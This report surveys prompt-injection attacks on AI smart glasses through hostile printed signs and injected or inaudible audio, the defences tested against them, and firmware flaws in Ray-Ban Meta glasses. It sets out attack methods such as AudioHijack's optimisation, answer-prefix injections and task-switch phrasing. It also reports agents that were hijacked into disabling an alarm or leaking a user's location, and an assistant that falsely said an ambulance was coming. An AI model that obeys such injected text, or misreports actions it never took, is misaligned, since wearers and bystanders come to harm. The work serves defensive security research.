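| Bias | 25% | 3% | 11.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Framing | 12% | 2% | 15.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Toxic | 7% | 0% | none |

The simple filter cut the average attack success rate across all goals from 27% to 3%, but its effect was uneven. The safety attack on Claude Sonnet 4 still worked in 23% of photographs, down from 62%, and the bias attack on Qwen3-VL-30B stayed at 8%.

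A lower attack success rate doesn't mean the wearer got a correct answer. If the filter blurs a real exit sign along with the hostile note, the attack fails but the wearer still doesn't learn where the exit is. The paper argues that the filter does little harm to normal use because it blurs selectively, but the main text reports no measurement of this. The obvious test would use menus, medicine labels and warning notices, many of which contain instructions. "Take two tablets with food" and "Do not enter" are both orders from someone other than the wearer, and a filter that blurred them would make the glasses less useful and sometimes less safe.

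The main text also doesn't report the added delay. OCR and a seven-billion-parameter model have to finish before the VLM can start, which would add to the several seconds that VisionClaw's users already waited for an answer.

A hostile sign can get past the filter in two ways. OCR may miss the words because they are faint, handwritten or in a script it isn't set up to read, or it may read them correctly and the language model may score them too low. The second problem is harder because a false statement of the kind SceneTAP adds to pictures, such as "Level floor ahead", contains no instruction and would be normal on a real sign.

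### Five looks at the same sign

A success rate of 15.3% per photograph sounds low until the wearer asks more than once. If each look is an independent trial with success probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ looks produces the attacker's answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.153$ and $n = 5$, this is $1 - 0.847^5 \approx 56\%$. For the safety attack on Claude Sonnet 4, where 23% of attempts got past the filter, it is 73%.

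Several looks at one sign may not be independent, though. If the scorer gives the wording 0.6, the sign passes every time, and if it gives 0.9, the filter blurs the sign whenever OCR can read it. If the result never changed between looks, the chance would still be 15.3% even after five looks. The true figure for a real sign is probably between 15.3% and 56%, because moving around changes the distance and angle but not the words.

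The starting figure is uncertain because it seems to represent 4 successes in 26 photographs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 35%. Over five independent looks, the chance of at least one success would then be between 20% and 88%.

How much one wrong answer matters depends on the goal. A wearer who is told four times that there are stairs and once that the path is flat has been warned, but if the wrong answer comes first, the four warnings may come too late.

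### Comparing a picture with its cleaned copy

The second defence works inside the VLM, and its full name is Token-Drift Gated Feature Pullback. A VLM's image encoder turns a picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small part of it. The defence encodes the original picture and the copy that TaCo-Guard has blurred, then measures how far each token differs between the two. It treats an unusually large difference, or drift, as a sign of hostile text. It then moves those tokens part of the way towards their cleaned versions, which can be written as

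$$z_i' = (1-\lambda_i)\, z_i + \lambda_i\, \hat{z}_i$$

where $z_i$ is a token from the original picture, $\hat{z}_i$ is the same token from the blurred copy, and $\lambda_i$ depends on how far the two differ. The aim is to weaken the hostile text without deleting everything around it.

The team calls this extra step a preliminary exploration and reports results for one goal, navigation, and two models. The attack's success rate fell from 34.6% to 7.6% for Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to 0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the drop seems to reflect a single photograph. TaCo-Guard's blurring alone produced exactly the same figures, so there is no evidence yet that the extra step adds any protection.

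The second defence is unlikely to add much protection, because it relies on TaCo-Guard for the cleaned copy. If the filter misses a hostile sign, the sign appears in both pictures, its tokens don't differ, and the second defence leaves it alone. Its main advantage would be preserving useful detail where the filter blurs too much, but the team didn't measure that. It also needs access to the VLM's internals, so an app developer who accesses Gemini or GPT over the internet can't use it.

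*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) also suppresses image tokens, but uses the model's gradients to locate them. In one example, a model was asked about food on a table, and an attack made it describe a teddy bear on a subway seat. With the defence, the model correctly answered that there was no food. Some of the paper's examples are images computed to hijack a particular model, which is a different problem from a printed notice.

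### Random masking and a vote

An earlier defence relies on the fragility of computed patterns. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, noticed that an adversarial patch usually stops working if someone blacks out a small random share of its pixels. Their defence, SmoothVLM, makes $N$ copies of the picture, blacks out random pixels in each, runs the VLM on every copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Let $X$ be the number of copies that resist the attack. If each copy resists independently with probability $\alpha$, and the vote succeeds when at least half of them do, its chance of success is

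$$P(X \ge N/2) = 1 - \sum_{k < N/2} \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\; \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

Voting over ten copies raises an $\alpha$ of 0.8 to a success probability of 99.4% but lowers an $\alpha$ of 0.4 to 37%, because it amplifies the more common outcome. Voting therefore helps only if masking already defeats the attack most of the time.

Random masking worked against the patches that Sun and colleagues tested. On LLaVA-1.5, using ten masked copies of each image cut the success rate of 300 previously working attacks to below 5%. An adaptive attack that included the random masking in the patch's optimisation almost never worked. The researchers suspect that the noise from masking makes it too hard to optimise a patch that forces a whole sentence out of a language model. They warn that the defence remains vulnerable to subtle changes spread over the entire picture.

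Plain lettering, by contrast, is still easy to read with a tenth of its pixels missing, so $\alpha$ would probably be low and the vote would confirm the attacker's answer. Computed patches are a lesser worry for glasses that use a commercial model. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations that succeeded about 94% of the time or more on the model they were built for, but at most 1.3% of the time on GPT-4o.

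SmoothVLM also has practical problems. It runs the VLM ten or more times for each picture, which the researchers say takes just under a minute. The vote, as they define it, checks each answer against the output the attacker wants, which a real assistant wouldn't know. Depending on the settings, the answers matched those the clean picture would have produced in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases.

### Telling the model to ignore signs

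The easiest defence to add is a system-prompt sentence telling the model to ignore any instructions it sees in the picture. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested it on robot planners in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They laid printed notes on a table beside three coloured baskets, photographed the scene from above and asked three VLMs where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. The command named or implied the blue basket. Over 5,670 trials, the 20 hostile notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%.

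Clearer commands didn't protect the robot. When the researchers spelled out the full sorting rule, the attack success rate against Gemini rose from 21.3% to 41.2%. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so a warning sentence can at least refer to something the model has noticed.

The warning sentence was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A second check of the plan was 85% to 100% effective, and masking all text before the picture reached the model stopped every attack. None of these defences hurt the robot's performance at sorting fruit, which requires no reading, but Samarakoon and colleagues point out that they may impair tasks that depend on labels.

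If the model in a pair of smart glasses ignored all writing, it couldn't translate a menu. A narrower rule, to read text but never obey it, would keep translation working and is probably the best of the easy options. It still fails when the wearer wants the assistant to act on a notice, such as when they ask "Which way do I go?" in front of a diversion sign.

Chang and colleagues studied conflicts between a user's instructions and text in the picture. The words "turn right" may steer a car round a roadblock or over a cliff, and the model can't tell which from the words alone. The researchers therefore tested image-editing and household-robot systems with both helpful and misleading text, and proposed a defence that adds two models. An observer extracts any instructions from the picture, and a judge decides whether the system should follow them or the user.

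| Model | Followed misleading text, before and after | Followed helpful text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

The second column shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. DeepSeek looked perfectly secure without any defence only because it ignored nearly all the text in the picture, including the warnings.

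With the observer but no judge, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases instead of 5.5%, perhaps because the sign's words then reached it as typed text, which many models give more weight. The judge's task was also easier in these tests than it would be on a street. The helpful text consisted of messages such as copyright notices and wet-paint warnings, while the misleading text often asked for something plainly unrelated or harmful. A false exit sign looks like a real one, so a judge would need other evidence, such as a map, to tell them apart.

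### When the attacker knows about the filter

*Devil in the Lens* tested TaCo-Guard on signs chosen to fool undefended models. Its main text reports no adaptive attack, in which the attacker searches for wordings that both fool the model and score below 0.7. Research on text suggests that this omission matters a great deal.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden answers). Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods that learn from failure. A program proposes several wordings, tries them on the defended system, keeps those that came closest and produces variations on them. These are some of the results for prompt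 injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |

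The researchers had measured attack success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Humans eventually beat every defence in a competition with more than 500 participants, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset.

The detectors are the defenses most similar to TaCo-Guard, which also uses a separate model to check whether text looks hostile. The wordings that got past the detectors rarely looked like attacks. Some presented the harmful step as a company policy or a routine requirement, and a detector strict enough to catch those would also flag a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers, who probably include most people who would tape a note to a wall.

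These results may not fully carry over to signs. The attacks could run to a paragraph or more, but a sign has to be short enough to read at a glance. The automated attack on the detectors also had access to their confidence scores, which a stranger usually wouldn't have. But TaCo-Guard's code is public, so an attacker could run the filter privately, see the score for each attempt and print only the most effective one.

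*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), which brings adaptive attacks to images, first found that older methods did badly against recent models. Conventional written instructions in a picture succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models when the goal was to reveal private information or issue a harmful tool call, and computed perturbations never succeeded. This is mildly good news for glasses, since it suggests that recent models often read words in a picture without obeying them. However, these goals were much harder to achieve than a wrong answer about an exit, since a tool call, for example, fails if a single character is wrong.

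Chen and colleagues then replaced the task description in the injected text with the opening of the answer the attacker wants, which the model tends to continue. For tool calls, this change alone raised the average success rate of a first attempt from 8.7% to 31.7%. With repeated refinement, the attack succeeded at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than 82% of the time on three open models. The injected text was one small line at the top of a digital image. The team didn't print or photograph it, so its success rate through smart glasses is unknown.

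The most promising defence so far is to train the model to resist injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B using text alone, then tested it with the *Repeat-After-Me* image attack. The attack's success rate was 0% for all three goals, even at the attack's setting of 1,600, compared with 77% to 100% for the undefended model and for one trained with the older Meta-SecAlign method. The trained model could also still read, which is almost as important for glasses. Its accuracy on questions about scanned documents dropped only from 96.0% to 95.2%.

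The developers ran this test themselves, and MetaSecAlign also looked strong until other people attacked it. The image attack learns from the defended model's replies, which makes it a much harder test than a fixed list of signs, but its creators didn't design it to beat *SecPO*. The harmful goals also required the model to leak data or call a tool. A sign that makes a false claim about the stairs gives no order, so training a model to ignore orders may do nothing to stop it from treating the claim as true.

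## Spoken instructions from someone other than the wearer, 2025–2026

A developer can tell a model to read text in images but never follow it as instructions, and the wearer can still give commands by voice. The same rule doesn't work for sound, because the wearer's commands reach the model as audio, along with everyone else's speech. The glasses therefore need a way to determine whose speech counts as a command.

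The usual answer is a wake word. But a wake word only shows that somebody said it.

### One phrase, a building full of glasses

At Meta's Connect conference in September 2025, the chef Jack Mancuso demonstrated Live AI, a mode in which Meta's glasses stream continuously so the wearer doesn't have to repeat the wake word. He said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" and asked what to do first to make a steak sauce. The assistant kept replying that he had already combined the base ingredients.

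Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said on Instagram that the live demo failed because the venue's loudspeakers broadcast Mancuso's words, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed all the Live AI traffic on its campus to a development server, in theory to protect the demo, and the extra sessions overwhelmed the server, according to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage*. Mark Zuckerberg had earlier blamed the Wi-Fi, as Lutz (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*.

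Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* and TechRadar give the same account, but both got it from Bosworth, so they don't confirm it independently. "Every" pair is probably an exaggeration, since some glasses must have been switched off or in their cases. An overloaded server would more likely cause a delay or an error message than a confident wrong answer. UploadVR suggests the server may have replayed answers from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration.

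The part about the wake word is easier to believe. Meta AI had no voice authentication at the time, whereas Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri could restrict sensitive commands to recognised voices. A stranger's voice from a loudspeaker had apparently opened a continuous stream on many of the audience's glasses, even though nobody was attacking them.

### When the model hears sound instead of a transcript

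Older attacks such as DolphinAttack and Light Commands hid a spoken command in ultrasound or a laser beam, but the device still had to recognise the words. If a model processes raw audio, an attacker can instead compute a sound that makes it produce a chosen reply, even if the sound contains no spoken instruction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, developed a method for this called AudioHijack. The user gives an assistant a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, and asks something about it. The attacker can alter the recording but can't see or change the request. This white-box attack adjusts the recording step by step to minimise a sum of three terms:

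$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[L(M(\hat{x}, c),\, r)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered recording, $c$ the user's request, $M$ the model and $r$ the reply the attacker wants. $L$ measures how far the model is from giving that reply. The program averages over 100 sample requests so that the recording also works with new ones.

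The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$, adds a penalty whenever the recording's share of the model's attention falls below a set minimum. The researchers included it because they noticed that when an attack failed on a new request, the model had usually given most of its attention to the request and little to the recording.

The middle term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$, keeps the change inconspicuous. Adding a computed pattern directly to a recording tends to produce a hiss. AudioHijack cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and passes each through a short filter that starts out as the echo of a real room. The program then adjusts the filters, with a penalty for moving far from that echo, so the result sounds like the same recording made in a slightly echoey room.

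Some models also block the gradients an attacker needs, because they convert sound into tokens by rounding each slice to the nearest entry in a fixed list. AudioHijack calculates gradients with a smooth approximation of this rounding and uses the real rounding when it runs the model.

The researchers tested 13 open models with 15-second recordings and 100 new requests for each target. The targets included refusing the user's request, stating false information, giving a phishing link and misusing a tool. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. SpeechGPT was the exception. The attack succeeded on it only 15% to 42% of the time, probably because its list of 1,000 audio tokens leaves the attacker little room for fine adjustment. Two other models sometimes corrected the false information later in the same reply.

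Chen and colleagues also used recordings they had created on their own computers to make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run searches, download files from an attacker's site and email out user information. Both companies have released open models closely related to their commercial ones, which makes a white-box attack more realistic. An attacker targeting glasses would likewise need a model closely related to the assistant's.

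The threat also depends on how the sound reaches the device. The paper's scenarios involve uploaded files, online videos and remote participants in a meeting, where the attacker controls the signal almost exactly. Sound from a loudspeaker in a café would be mixed with echoes and other people's voices, and would change as the wearer moved. An attacker could include those effects in the optimisation, but success rates measured on files don't show how well that would work.

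### Talking over the user

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals and plays an instruction while the user is speaking. The two sounds mix at the microphone, so the assistant receives both requests at once.

To make the hidden instruction strong enough for the model to detect, the researchers amplify it, even out its loud and quiet parts, and fit it into the time the user is talking. To make the model follow it instead of the user's request, they begin it with words that suggest a change of task. Openings that announced the end of the previous task worked best, with an average success rate of 60.79%. Those that imitated the end of the model's own reasoning succeeded 19.72% of the time.

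The team sorted ten attacks into three classes by what a person nearby would perceive. Inaudible attacks use frequencies that people can't hear or can barely hear. Low-intelligibility attacks distort speech until it resembles noise. Semantic-confusion attacks use clear speech that the user may not follow because it is too fast or in another language or dialect. The benchmark contains 2,160 attack recordings covering eight kinds of task, from smart-home control to banking.

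The researchers played the mixtures to agents based on 11 models and recorded which simulated tools each agent tried to use. In one example, the user asked for more air conditioning and the agent switched off the burglar alarm. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Class | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | inaudible | 81.55% | 92.0% |
| High frequency | inaudible | 70.55% | 86.5% |
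| Pulse | low intelligibility | 75.50% | 91.0% |
| Noise texture | low intelligibility | 48.95% | 74.0% |
| Spectral scramble | low intelligibility | 32.95% | 66.0% |
| Spectral inversion | low intelligibility | 7.59% | 26.0% |
| Whisper | low intelligibility | 5.77% | 16.0% |
| Foreign language | semantic confusion | 72.36% | 90.5% |
| Dialect | semantic confusion | 56.18% | 70.5% |
| Altered speed | semantic confusion | 42.32% | 78.5% |

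Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with an average of 69.10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least, with 26.95%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so Flash-Lite's low average may mean only that it is bad at following spoken instructions of any kind. In the tests with printed signs, models that read better were also often easier to mislead.

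The DolphinAttack row needs some caution because the tests used digital mixtures, which can't reproduce how a particular device's microphones respond to ultrasound. The 81.55% probably shows how readily models follow a second voice once the microphone has picked it up. A language model, Qwen-Max, also helped judge the results. The paper warns that a simulated tool call doesn't prove that a real product would carry out the action.

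Most attacks also kept the assistant from completing the user's own request. Gemini 3 Pro's completion rate fell from 93% to 41%, and the average across all models fell from 75.95% to 25.22%. A user who asks for the weather and doesn't get it has some reason to be suspicious, but assistants mishear requests so often that many people would just ask again.

### Distance, angle and twenty volunteers

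Attacks were less successful in tests through real microphones. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, the average success rate was 69% from straight ahead and 28% from the side. Some combinations of model and attack still worked about half the time from the side.

Success generally fell with distance, most sharply for inaudible attacks and less for foreign speech. The researchers tested foreign speech on three further models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. They present these as individual cases, so the result shows that the attack can work at 5 metres but gives little indication of how often.

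Precise timing seems to matter little. In the mixed recordings, the attack worked as well or better when it covered more of the user's speech. Completion rates for the user's own task fell, and were often below 20% when the attack covered more than three-quarters of the speech.

To test whether people notice injected commands, the team recruited 20 volunteers from its own laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing. Each asked a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate other apps, to check the weather and plan a route. The researchers injected other commands during the request, and the volunteers did not know the timing or type of attack. Each person completed 30 trials, indoors and outdoors.

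Few volunteers noticed the inaudible attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time. They often noticed the low-intelligibility sounds. With dialect and similar attacks, people tended to hear a voice without understanding the command. That may be enough for an attacker, since hearing an unfamiliar language on a train doesn't usually alarm people. However, the volunteers all made the same request, and they came from an audio-security laboratory, so they were not typical phone users.

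In a separate demonstration, an injected command made the phone share the user's live location in a map app and text the link to the attacker. This is the paper's most concrete result, but it is a single case, and the office where it takes place is noisy in the text but quiet in the illustration. The team reported its findings to Doubao and doesn't claim that the company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

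The equipment for the ultrasonic attack included a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. Foreign speech needs only an ordinary loudspeaker.

### A microphone on the face

Liu and colleagues did not test smart glasses, and they list glasses among the devices that still need testing. The position of the microphones could make a large difference. In open air, doubling the distance from a sound source halves the sound pressure, so if two people speak equally loudly, the wearer's advantage in decibels is roughly

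$$20 \log_{10}\frac{d_a}{d_w}$$

where $d_a$ is the distance from the attacker to the microphone and $d_w$ the distance from the wearer's mouth. For an attacker 2 metres away, the advantage is about 14 decibels on a phone held 40 cm from the user's mouth and 26 decibels on glasses with a microphone 10 cm away. The attacker's voice would then be only a quarter as strong, relative to the wearer's, as it is on the phone. Real rooms reflect sound and mouths point forwards, so this is only an estimate. Beam-forming towards the mouth should weaken the attacker's voice further.

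An attacker could restore the balance by playing the sound at four times the pressure. That would make audible speech much more obvious, though it wouldn't necessarily reveal an ultrasonic attack.

The advantage disappears when the wearer stops talking, so an attacker can wait for a pause during an always-on session and speak then. It also shrinks whenever the wearer wants the glasses to pick up other people's speech, as when translating or remembering a conversation. Software that suppressed every voice but the wearer's would be safer, but it would make both features useless.

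### Looking for a second voice

Liu and colleagues propose a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which screens the sound before the agent receives it. It needs no sample of the user's voice and works in three stages:

1. A neural network separates the recording into a dominant track and a weaker one. If the weaker track is almost silent, CADV lets the recording through.
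2. A second network turns each track into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. If the two lists are similar enough, CADV assumes that one person produced both tracks. The required similarity varies with the relative loudness of the tracks.
3. Speech recognition transcribes the weaker track. CADV ignores laughter, interjections and anything too short to be an instruction.

CADV blocks the input only if it finds a second track that contains meaningful words in a different voice. It detected more than 80% of several types of attack, with a high of 96%. The average success rate of the ten attacks fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. Two ordinary defences that add warnings to the prompt were less effective on the one model used for the comparison.

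The success rate of high-frequency attacks fell from 70.55% to 2.32%, but DolphinAttack still succeeded 33.95% of the time and foreign speech 29.00%. The paper describes CADV as especially good at detecting DolphinAttack, yet if CADV had blocked more than 80% of the recordings, fewer than 20% could have succeeded. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

CADV's false alarm rate depends heavily on background sound. The team mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six kinds of background sound. CADV blocked none of the requests at a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus, 1.5% in a park, 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. It could require confirmation instead of blocking requests, but wearers in a meeting would soon tire of confirming about one in three.

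CADV also has a weakness that matters more for glasses than for a phone. It looks for a disagreement between two voices but does not identify which one belongs to the owner. If the attacker speaks while the wearer is silent, CADV may find only one voice and have nothing to compare it with. The researchers acknowledge that a recording or a good clone of the user's voice could also pass the second stage.

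The paper does not report how much delay CADV adds. There must be some, because separation, speaker comparison and transcription all have to finish before the agent can safely act. The researchers leave the balance between speed, battery use and accuracy to future work.

### Checking where the voice comes from

Sound from the wearer's mouth reaches the microphones on the glasses in a particular order and at particular strengths, which the glasses can use as information that a single recording lacks. Sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel 10 cm, so the wearer's voice reaches the nose before it reaches behind the ears, while a voice from the left reaches the left arm of the frame first.

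In *AuthGlass*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype to exploit these differences. Its frame holds 14 ordinary microphones, and each nose pad contains a sensor that picks up vibrations conducted through the head. All 16 channels record in sync at 96,000 samples a second.

The team recorded 42 people saying 15 short phrases, such as "Pay the bill", six times each, for 3,780 genuine recordings. They then replayed these as attacks, in seven sets. In one set, the glasses sat on an artificial head and torso that played the phrases through its mouth. In the other six, a loudspeaker played them from 1 metre in front, behind and on either side, and from 50 cm and 25 cm in front.

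The first check, AuthG-Live, tests whether the sound comes from a living person wearing the glasses. For each microphone, it averages the delay and loudness relative to a central microphone over the phrase, then compares the results with the average pattern for genuine wearers. The researchers set separate thresholds for delay and loudness so that 97% of genuine phrases pass each. A phrase must pass both, so the check could accept anywhere from 94% to 97% of genuine phrases.

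AuthG-Live is trained only on genuine speech. Several rival detectors were nearly perfect against the attack they were trained on but much worse against new ones, probably because they had learned to recognise a particular loudspeaker.

The team also selected channels from its prototype to imitate the microphone layouts of two commercial products, and reduced the recordings to 16,000 samples a second. These are the accuracy figures:

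| Layout | Loudspeaker 50 cm to 1 m away | Loudspeaker 25 cm in front | Artificial head wearing the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prototype | above 96% | above 96% | 76% |
| Best seven microphones | above 96% | above 96% | above 96% |
| Imitation of Ray-Ban Meta, five microphones | above 95% | about 96% | about 50% |
| Imitation of Rokid, four microphones | above 96% | about 50% | about 50% |

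An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, because half of the test recordings were attacks. The last column matters least for the danger discussed here, because an attacker must take the glasses before using an artificial head. A hostile voice on the street resembles the loudspeaker tests, in which the Ray-Ban layout performed well. That layout doesn't exactly match the real glasses, which have a microphone in the right nose pad that may make the check more accurate.

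A much bigger gap is that the paper reports no test of overlapping speech, since the loudspeaker played alone. When the wearer and an attacker speak together, as in the phone experiments, the wearer's louder voice may dominate the averages and cause the attacker's words to be accepted too. The genuine recordings also come from a quiet room, with seated speakers who kept their heads fairly still.

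### Recognising the owner

The second check, AuthG-Net, tests whether the voice belongs to the owner (speaker verification). It is meant to stop a thief who can pass the liveness check by wearing the glasses and speaking normally. A neural network combines the sound of the voice, the vibrations from the nose pads and the differences between microphones. Training discourages it from relying on the words, so the owner doesn't have to record every command in advance.

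AuthG-Net was more than 97% accurate with all its sensors, and lost only about one percentage point when people said phrases they hadn't enrolled with. Without the vibration sensors, which many commercial glasses lack, accuracy was about 94% with the Rokid layout and 91.04% with a single ordinary microphone.

These figures make the task look easier than it would be in use. The network had to identify the speaker from a group of enrolled people, apparently six at a time, since the 42 participants were divided into seven test groups. Real glasses would have to reject any speaker except the owner. In addition, 37 of the participants spoke English with a Chinese accent, and 41 were students.

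Attacks using synthetic voices remain largely untested. *AuthGlass* includes AI-generated speech in its threat model, but all its attack recordings were replays of real people, and it lists high-quality voice synthesis as future work. AuthG-Live should reject a cloned voice from a loudspeaker about as well as a recorded one, because it checks where the sound comes from rather than whose voice it resembles. AuthG-Net lacks this protection if it relies only on the ordinary microphones, because cloning copies the sound of a voice.

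Both checks ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. A simplified version took about 1.5 seconds regardless of the command's length and drew an average of 2.72 watts above idle. A battery that fits in a spectacle frame couldn't supply that for long. The phone could run the checks instead, but the glasses would have to send it each microphone channel separately. An app like VisionClaw's, which reduces the sound to one channel, discards the information that AuthG-Live needs.

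## Flaws in the glasses, the phone app and the wireless link, 2026

A sign with hostile text can succeed as an attack even when every component works as designed. The camera photographs the sign, the phone forwards the picture and the model reads it. Other attacks depend on a mistake in ordinary software, such as a missing check. A manufacturer can usually fix such a mistake with an update, but nobody has yet found an update that makes a model reliably ignore hostile text.

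The simplest way for an attacker to exploit a software flaw is to copy the wearer's stored photos and videos from the glasses or the phone, which doesn't involve the AI model.

An attacker who gets between the camera and the model can also replace the picture the model receives. An attacker who has compromised the phone app could use computed patterns that printing and photographing would spoil, by inserting them after the app compresses the frame. The pattern would still have to work on a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

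Changing the answer on its way back to the wearer is easier, because the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Ashok Kumar, who runs the security firm RAH Infotech, warns of this in NDTV Profit's *'Nightmare'* but gives no example. The closest demonstration is the hostile library in *Evil Vizier* that talked over the assistant on a Quest headset.

A wearer might struggle to spot a fake answer, because genuine ones can be just as wrong. The Dutch data protection authority simulated an emergency and asked AI glasses for resuscitation advice. One pair replied several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one, according to Blik op nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*.

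An attacker who can run code on the glasses may be able to do all of these things, depending on the code's permissions.

### A missing check on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

*Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses*, by the vulnerability researcher pamoutaf (2026), is the most detailed public account of such a flaw. In July she set out to attack a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and she eventually found two ways to run her own software on them.

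Meta's toolkit for outside developers needs a helper app on the glasses. The Meta AI app on the phone downloads the helper app and sends it to the glasses, which install it. Through version 126 of their firmware (built-in software), the glasses didn't check that the helper app came from Meta. The researcher made the phone send her own app instead, and the glasses installed it.

Digital signatures are meant to prevent this. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the software's contents, and the device checks it with the corresponding public key. If anyone changes the software, the signature no longer matches. The substitute app had a signature, but the researcher had made it with her own key. It proved only that nobody had altered the app since she signed it, so the glasses also needed to check whose key it was.

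The app gave her a command line on the glasses, which she could use from the phone over Wi-Fi. The glasses run a version of Android, which gives each app its own user account with limited permissions. Her commands ran under one of these accounts, which could use the network but had no special privileges. The access stopped working after about five days, while she was still looking for a way to gain more control. She doesn't know whether Meta had noticed her or simply fixed the flaw.

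Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, points out that the researcher didn't demonstrate any theft of footage. Software with access to the camera or stored recordings could send footage to an attacker, but nobody has shown that her code had such access. According to Cybernews' *Watch Me*, Arntz's company, Malwarebytes, warned that whoever ran the code would have complete control of the glasses. Arntz's article makes the much weaker claim that the person who controls the phone would have this control.

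From version 127, the glasses checked the helper app's signature, but a settings file sent from the phone could turn the check off, and the glasses checked only that file's format. Changing one byte of the file made them accept the unofficial app again. Google made a similar mistake with Glass in 2013, when it let any QR code in a photograph change the network settings. A manufacturer can prevent this kind of bypass by signing the settings file too, or by leaving out the option to turn the check off.

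The researcher reported her work to Meta and accepted a bounty after disputing the amount. Cybernews says the second bypass seems to be patched, and Hackaday's *Hacking Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) says the published steps don't work on newer firmware. Neither article quotes a statement from Meta.

### Who could have used the flaw

Both methods required control of the paired phone, including the ability to change how Meta's app behaved while running. An owner has that control, but a stranger would first have to take over the owner's phone, and could then probably get any photos already copied to it without touching the glasses. Using these methods to plant code on a borrowed pair before returning it would also achieve little, because the helper app ran only when a developer's app on the phone started a session.

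The owner is the person most likely to use the flaw, so some commenters on Hacker News objected to calling it a vulnerability, according to Cybernews. They argued that people should be free to run their own code on a device they have bought. Others replied that the firmware is the main thing that stops the glasses from becoming a spying tool. This reply seems stronger for glasses than for most gadgets, because the firmware also protects bystanders, who have no say in what the owner installs.

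A flaw in the radio software can be more dangerous, because the attacker may only have to be nearby. In a 2024 conference talk, Baz and Guzu described how they had run code remotely by exploiting a flaw in the Bluetooth software of Meta's first-generation smart glasses.

Few outsiders seem to have looked for other flaws in Meta's glasses. The 2026 research began with the previous year's target list for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. A friend told pamoutaf that no contestant had attempted the glasses. The small number of published flaws is therefore weak evidence that the glasses have few.

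### Cheap glasses that accept strangers

Arntz calls some cheaper glasses a "security disaster", and tests commissioned for an investigation by Australia's ABC News support him. They found more than a dozen weaknesses in low-cost glasses, their phone app HeyCyan and an associated website, according to Biometric Update's *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*.

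Some of the glasses let phones connect over Bluetooth without a password, so a stranger within range could control them and copy the photos and videos stored on them. In some cases the attacker could also intercept pictures and sound sent to the phone. The glasses also broadcast an identifier over Bluetooth, which an attacker could combine with a flaw in the website to find the user's email address and date of birth.

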